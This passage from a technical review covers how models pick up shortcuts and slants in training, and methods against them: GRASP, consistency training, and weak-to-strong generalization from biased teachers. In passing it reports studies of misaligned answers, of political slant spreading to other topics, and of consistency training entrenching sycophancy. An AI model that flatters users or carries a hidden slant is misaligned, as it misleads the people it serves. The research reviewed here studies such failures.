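The second test, on bad medical advice in a much smaller model, was less one-sided. GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Removing the component from the activations only when the model answers reduced them to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of 800 questions and did much worse on the medical task. Removing it from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but gave the best score on the medical task.

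The third test is the closest to a partly reliable correlation. Its training data were 3,407 finance posts from Reddit, of which 70% leaned to the political right and 30% were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP it rose to 39.7%, a little less than half as much. The quality of financial advice, on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 in the original model to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

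The three tests show that GRASP can stop an unwanted character or slant from spreading to other subjects. None of them reversed a cue at test time. The neutral posts are not counterexamples in the usual sense, because political leaning did not predict a correct label. GRASP has not been tested on a classifier that relies on a background or an annotation.

### Training a model to agree with itself

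Consistency training, described earlier for prompts with and without a hint, also includes methods that train a model on its own answers. These methods need no correct labels, but an answer can be consistent and wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods on models that had already learned unwanted behaviour. The title refers mainly to the results on sycophancy, and the paper found no systematic effect on shortcuts.

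Their shortcut experiment used the same restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned models on data where ambiance correlated with high ratings, applied consistency training, and tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the shortcut on an average of 40.3% of these reviews. The table shows the average change for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

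| Method | Change in shortcut-following, points | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most confident of three answers | +2.2 | 28% |
| Generate answers in three ways, keep the one a ranking model prefers | −3.9 | 61% |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | +2.5 | 36% |
| Revise a draft answer | +0.1 | 48% |
| Add the model's own score to its answer | −2.7 | 60% |
| Match internal activations between paired prompts | +9.5 | 30% |
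| Match outputs between paired prompts | −13.2 | 70% |

Across 173 runs, including those with larger models, shortcut-following decreased in 86. No single method had a statistically significant effect, but individual runs varied enough that a model could come out noticeably better or worse.

The first five methods are limited because their new training answers come from a model that has learned the shortcut, and the procedure doesn't check those answers against correct ratings. Africa and Mani also trained models on the models' own single most likely answers, without selection, and again found little change, with an average increase of 1.2 points.

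The seemingly more promising 13-point reduction from matching outputs may partly reflect damage to the models. Across all the unwanted behaviours tested, models trained this way averaged 26% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 52–53% for models trained with the first five methods. A model that has lost much of its ability may follow a shortcut less without rating reviews any better.

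At 70 billion parameters, shortcut-following fell in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. The ten runs are not independent, because they tested five methods on only two models with one random seed. It is still unclear whether larger models benefit.

### What each method must know in advance

The methods differ in how much someone has to know about the shortcut and in whether the training data must contain counterexamples.

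| Method | Knowledge needed before training | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | yes |
| Inoculation prompting | The shortcut's identity, in words | no |
| Stratified inoculation | Which examples are clean | yes |
| GRASP | Nothing specific, if the shortcut dominates the weight change | no |
| Consistency training on the model's own answers | Nothing | no |
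| Consistency training on paired prompts | A cue to add to the prompt | no |
| DPO or KTO in place of SFT | Nothing about the shortcut, but examples of worse answers | no |

Inoculation needs less detailed information than group DRO and, unlike it, can work at p = 1. Inoculation is most useful when the shortcut is part of the content. If the shortcut is a separate field, such as a reward score beside an answer, deleting the field before training is simpler.

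GRASP doesn't require the shortcut's name or group labels, but it always finds a largest component, even if that component is harmless. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the component and judging whether it represents a correlation worth removing. Checking the result with a reversed cue also requires knowing the shortcut.

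## Strong models trained on labels from a weaker model that took the shortcut

In most of the experiments so far, counterexamples had correct labels, but that isn't guaranteed when another model supplies the labels. A model that relies on the shortcut makes most of its mistakes on counterexamples, so it is most likely to mislabel the examples that could teach a new model to ignore the shortcut.

### Learning from a weaker model

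Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one and end up better than it. They were interested in how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. Their set-up has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the *teacher*, on correct labels, and use it to label new examples.
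2. Fine-tune a larger pre-trained model, the *student*, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They measure success by the *performance gap recovered*,

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the model from step 3. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. An extra loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward models.

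The student can surpass the teacher because pre-training has already given it a good representation of the task. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, point to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher labels these correctly by using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from the same labels. An image of a cow on grass is one such example, but its label can be predicted from the grass as well as from the cow, so it doesn't train the student to rely on the cow rather than the grass.

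Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student's performance depends on how much of the teacher's error the student can represent, so the teacher's accuracy alone does not determine it. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student that represents backgrounds well can easily reproduce mistakes that follow the background, but random mistakes would be hard to reproduce on new images.

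### Two minority fractions

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this problem directly. The paper calls the share of counterexamples in a data set its *minority fraction*. If every example carries the shortcut, this fraction is 1 − p, so it is 0.5 for balanced data.

The minority fraction in the teacher's labelled training data, m_T, can differ a good deal from m_U, the minority fraction in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. For example, a hospital might train the teacher on its own records and then use it to label records from elsewhere.

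The main theorem gives the expected error of both models. It simplifies when the student has plenty of unlabelled data and the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

teacher: d + D · (t − m_T)²

student: 1 + D · (m_U − m_T)²,

where t is the minority fraction at test. D measures how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's representation, and d, which is at least 2, grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the groups. The student's gain is the first error minus the second. It is largest when m_U equals m_T and shrinks with the square of the difference between them.

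In this simplified case, the student's formula does not contain t, so the student can't represent how the teacher's mistakes vary with the group. It learns a single rule that reflects the teacher's average behaviour on the unlabelled data. Fitting the teacher makes its errors largely cancel out across the mix of groups in the teacher's training data. If the unlabelled data has a different mix, the errors no longer cancel, and the student learns the remaining error as if it were part of the task.

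In one example, the teacher's training data has a minority fraction of 0.4, the unlabelled data has a fraction of 0.1, and the test set is balanced. Liu and colleagues calculate that the student in this case does worse than the teacher if D is more than 12.5 · (d − 1), however much unlabelled data it gets. The table uses d = 2 and D = 25, which is twice the threshold, and adds two rows for a more biased teacher.

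| Minority fraction, teacher's data | Minority fraction, unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

In the last two rows, balancing the data, a standard remedy for shortcuts, surprisingly raises the student's error from 1 to 5, because the biased teacher has to label many more examples of a kind it has rarely seen.

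The best fraction m_U moves away from m_T if the student also represents the groups in a way that overlaps with the teacher's representation. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with m_T = 0.1 and a balanced test, the best m_U rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the groups moved further apart in the student's representation.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The task is to predict a number instead of a class, the features follow normal distributions, and training adjusts only linear weights on fixed representations. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. Both models can represent the correct rule exactly, and the teacher would learn it perfectly from unlimited data. The teacher's errors come only from training on a limited number of noisy labels, so the theorem doesn't cover teachers that would rely on the shortcut even with unlimited data.

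### Experiments with images

Liu and colleagues then tested the prediction on Waterbirds and three other image collections. In BFFHQ, a collection of faces, age is correlated with gender. In BG-COCO, which they made, cats are usually indoors and dogs outdoors. ImageNet-9 has nine object classes, each with typical backgrounds.

The experiments used five pre-trained image models, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, in all ten possible pairs. The less accurate model in each pair was the teacher, so the roles could change from one data set to another. The experiments trained only the last layer of each model and tested on balanced images. The gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's.

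In one series, the teacher's training data were balanced, and Liu and colleagues raised the minority fraction of the unlabelled data from zero. In the other, the teacher's data had the original correlation, and they raised that fraction from the same level to 0.5. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the predicted direction.

| Data set | Original minority fraction | Balanced teacher, gain rose: average / worst group | Biased teacher, gain fell: average / worst group |
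|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 10 / 10 | 7 / 8 |
| BFFHQ | 0.005 | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| BG-COCO | 0.05 | 9 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0 | 7 / – | 9 / – |

When the teacher and the unlabelled data were equally biased, the students beat their teachers on average in all four collections. With these teachers, more balanced unlabelled data usually made the students worse. Average accuracy mostly changed by a few points, and worst-group accuracy by somewhat more.

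The results agree well with the theory, but they are less extensive than 40 pairs might suggest, because all the pairs are drawn from the same five models. The experiments also don't show what happens with language models or when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) did include text in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They found that students often did worse than their teachers when the data changed, though they did not study shortcuts in particular.

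### When counterexamples support the shortcut

Suppose there are two classes and the teacher labels a share b of the counterexamples correctly. On the counterexamples, the intended feature matches the teacher's label in a share b of cases, and the shortcut matches it in the remaining 1 − b. The two features point to the same class on all other examples, so the intended feature predicts the teacher's labels better than the shortcut does only if b is above one half. If all the labels were correct, b would be 1 and the intended feature would be the better predictor.

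The well-tuned ERM network on Waterbirds got about 73% of each rare group right, so its labels for those groups would still match the bird more often than the background. The network that stopped after one pass got only 6.7% of its worst group right. If it labelled more images from that group, most of the labels would match the background, and the student would get more evidence for using it.

Even a teacher that is right on more than half of the counterexamples can do harm. The model from the first section is right on 97% of examples where the shortcut holds and 57% where it fails. If 5% of the unlabelled examples are counterexamples, 5% of its labels are wrong. If half are counterexamples, 23% are wrong, and more than nine in ten of those errors match the shortcut's answer. The errors also follow a pattern, probably concentrating on images where the bird is small or unusual, and a student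 with a detailed representation can learn to reproduce that pattern.

A few hundred correctly labelled counterexamples helped BERT use word order. A teacher that relied on word overlap would have labelled many of the same sentences "entailment", and those labels would have supported the word-overlap rule.

### Retraining on the most confident examples

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a second round of training:

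1. Train the student on all the teacher's labels as usual.
2. Measure how uncertain the student is about each unlabelled example by the *entropy* of its prediction, −Σ P · ln P, where the sum runs over the classes. For two classes, this is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.06 when they are 99% and 1%.
3. Keep a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest entropy.
4. Retrain the student on these examples, still with the teacher's labels but with a gentler loss.

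The loss is *generalised cross-entropy*,

(1 − Pᵏ)/k,

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and k is a setting between 0 and 1. As k approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −ln P. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the usual loss is 4.6, while with k = 0.7 the new one is 1.4. A label that the student firmly rejects therefore has less influence.

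The procedure needs no group labels because it ranks examples only by the student's own predictions, but choosing its settings may require them. Liu and colleagues tried several values of k and several shares. Where they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced test images, and building a balanced set requires knowing the groups.

The table shows the relative improvement over a student trained only once, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 66% counts as 10%.

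| Data set | Balanced teacher, biased unlabelled data: average / worst group | Biased teacher, balanced unlabelled data: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% / – | 11.2% / – |

The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, data set and setting. In all three exceptions, the teacher was biased, the unlabelled data were balanced, and the pair included a model called MAE. On Waterbirds, the method also improved accuracy more than the confidence term from the original weak-to-strong experiments did.

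When the teacher is biased, the method works largely by discarding counterexamples to the shortcut. The examples on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority groups, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Using all the examples in the second round, instead of just the confident ones, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4. Group DRO and Just Train Twice give counterexamples more weight, which makes sense when the labels are right.

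The mismatch theory does not explain why retraining also helped with a balanced teacher and biased unlabelled data, because removing counterexamples in that case would widen the gap between the two fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from depending on just one. In this setting, the gentler loss and the selection contributed about equally.

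### When confidence selects the wrong examples

The student's confidence is useful only if it tends to be low where the teacher is wrong. A student that has learned the shortcut thoroughly may classify a small waterbird in front of a vivid forest as a landbird with high confidence. The teacher gave the same label, so the image passes the filter with its wrong label. The gentler loss doesn't help, because the student's prediction already matches the label. Retraining then reinforces the mistake.

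This is most likely when the teacher is wrong on most counterexamples, or when the shortcut is much easier for the student to extract than the intended feature. Long training could cause a different problem, because a student that has memorised every label may be confident about all of them, which would make the ranking little use for identifying the correct ones.

Training a model on its own predictions has a similar limit. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) reports that self-training can reduce reliance on a shortcut once the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but that it lowered accuracy when the starting classifier was only 72% accurate.

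Language models can also favour the wrong feature when reliable labels are missing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels or labels for easy examples only. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from all but one of the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

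A weak teacher's high confidence in a label can be a sign that it used a shortcut. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways to train a student on a weak teacher's labels. One method the agents found gives priority to examples where the teacher is moderately confident, at around 89%, because greater confidence may come from a shortcut and lower confidence from noise. It recovered 75% of the performance gap on a chat data set, while the best of four earlier methods tuned by people recovered 23%. One of those four trained on confident labels. The new method also used three other signals, so the priority given to moderate confidence may not explain the improvement. Another of the agents' methods began with the teacher's most confident labels and recovered 68%. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's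 production training, it brought no clear gain.

*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the teacher's labels with a small network instead of by confidence. The network is trained on examples with known labels to predict, from the teacher's internal representation, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. The student then trains only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. If the examples with known labels include few counterexamples to the shortcut, though, the network might learn to rate the teacher's label as correct whenever an image has a typical background.

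Some correct labels are needed to tell whether a student does better than its teacher. Li and Cai constructed two situations with the same inputs, teacher labels and trained students, but different correct answers. A student trained on one teacher's labels does better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Without correct labels, no procedure can tell the two situations apart, however much unlabelled data it has. When the teacher may have used a shortcut, the most informative examples to label correctly are those on which the shortcut and the intended feature disagree.
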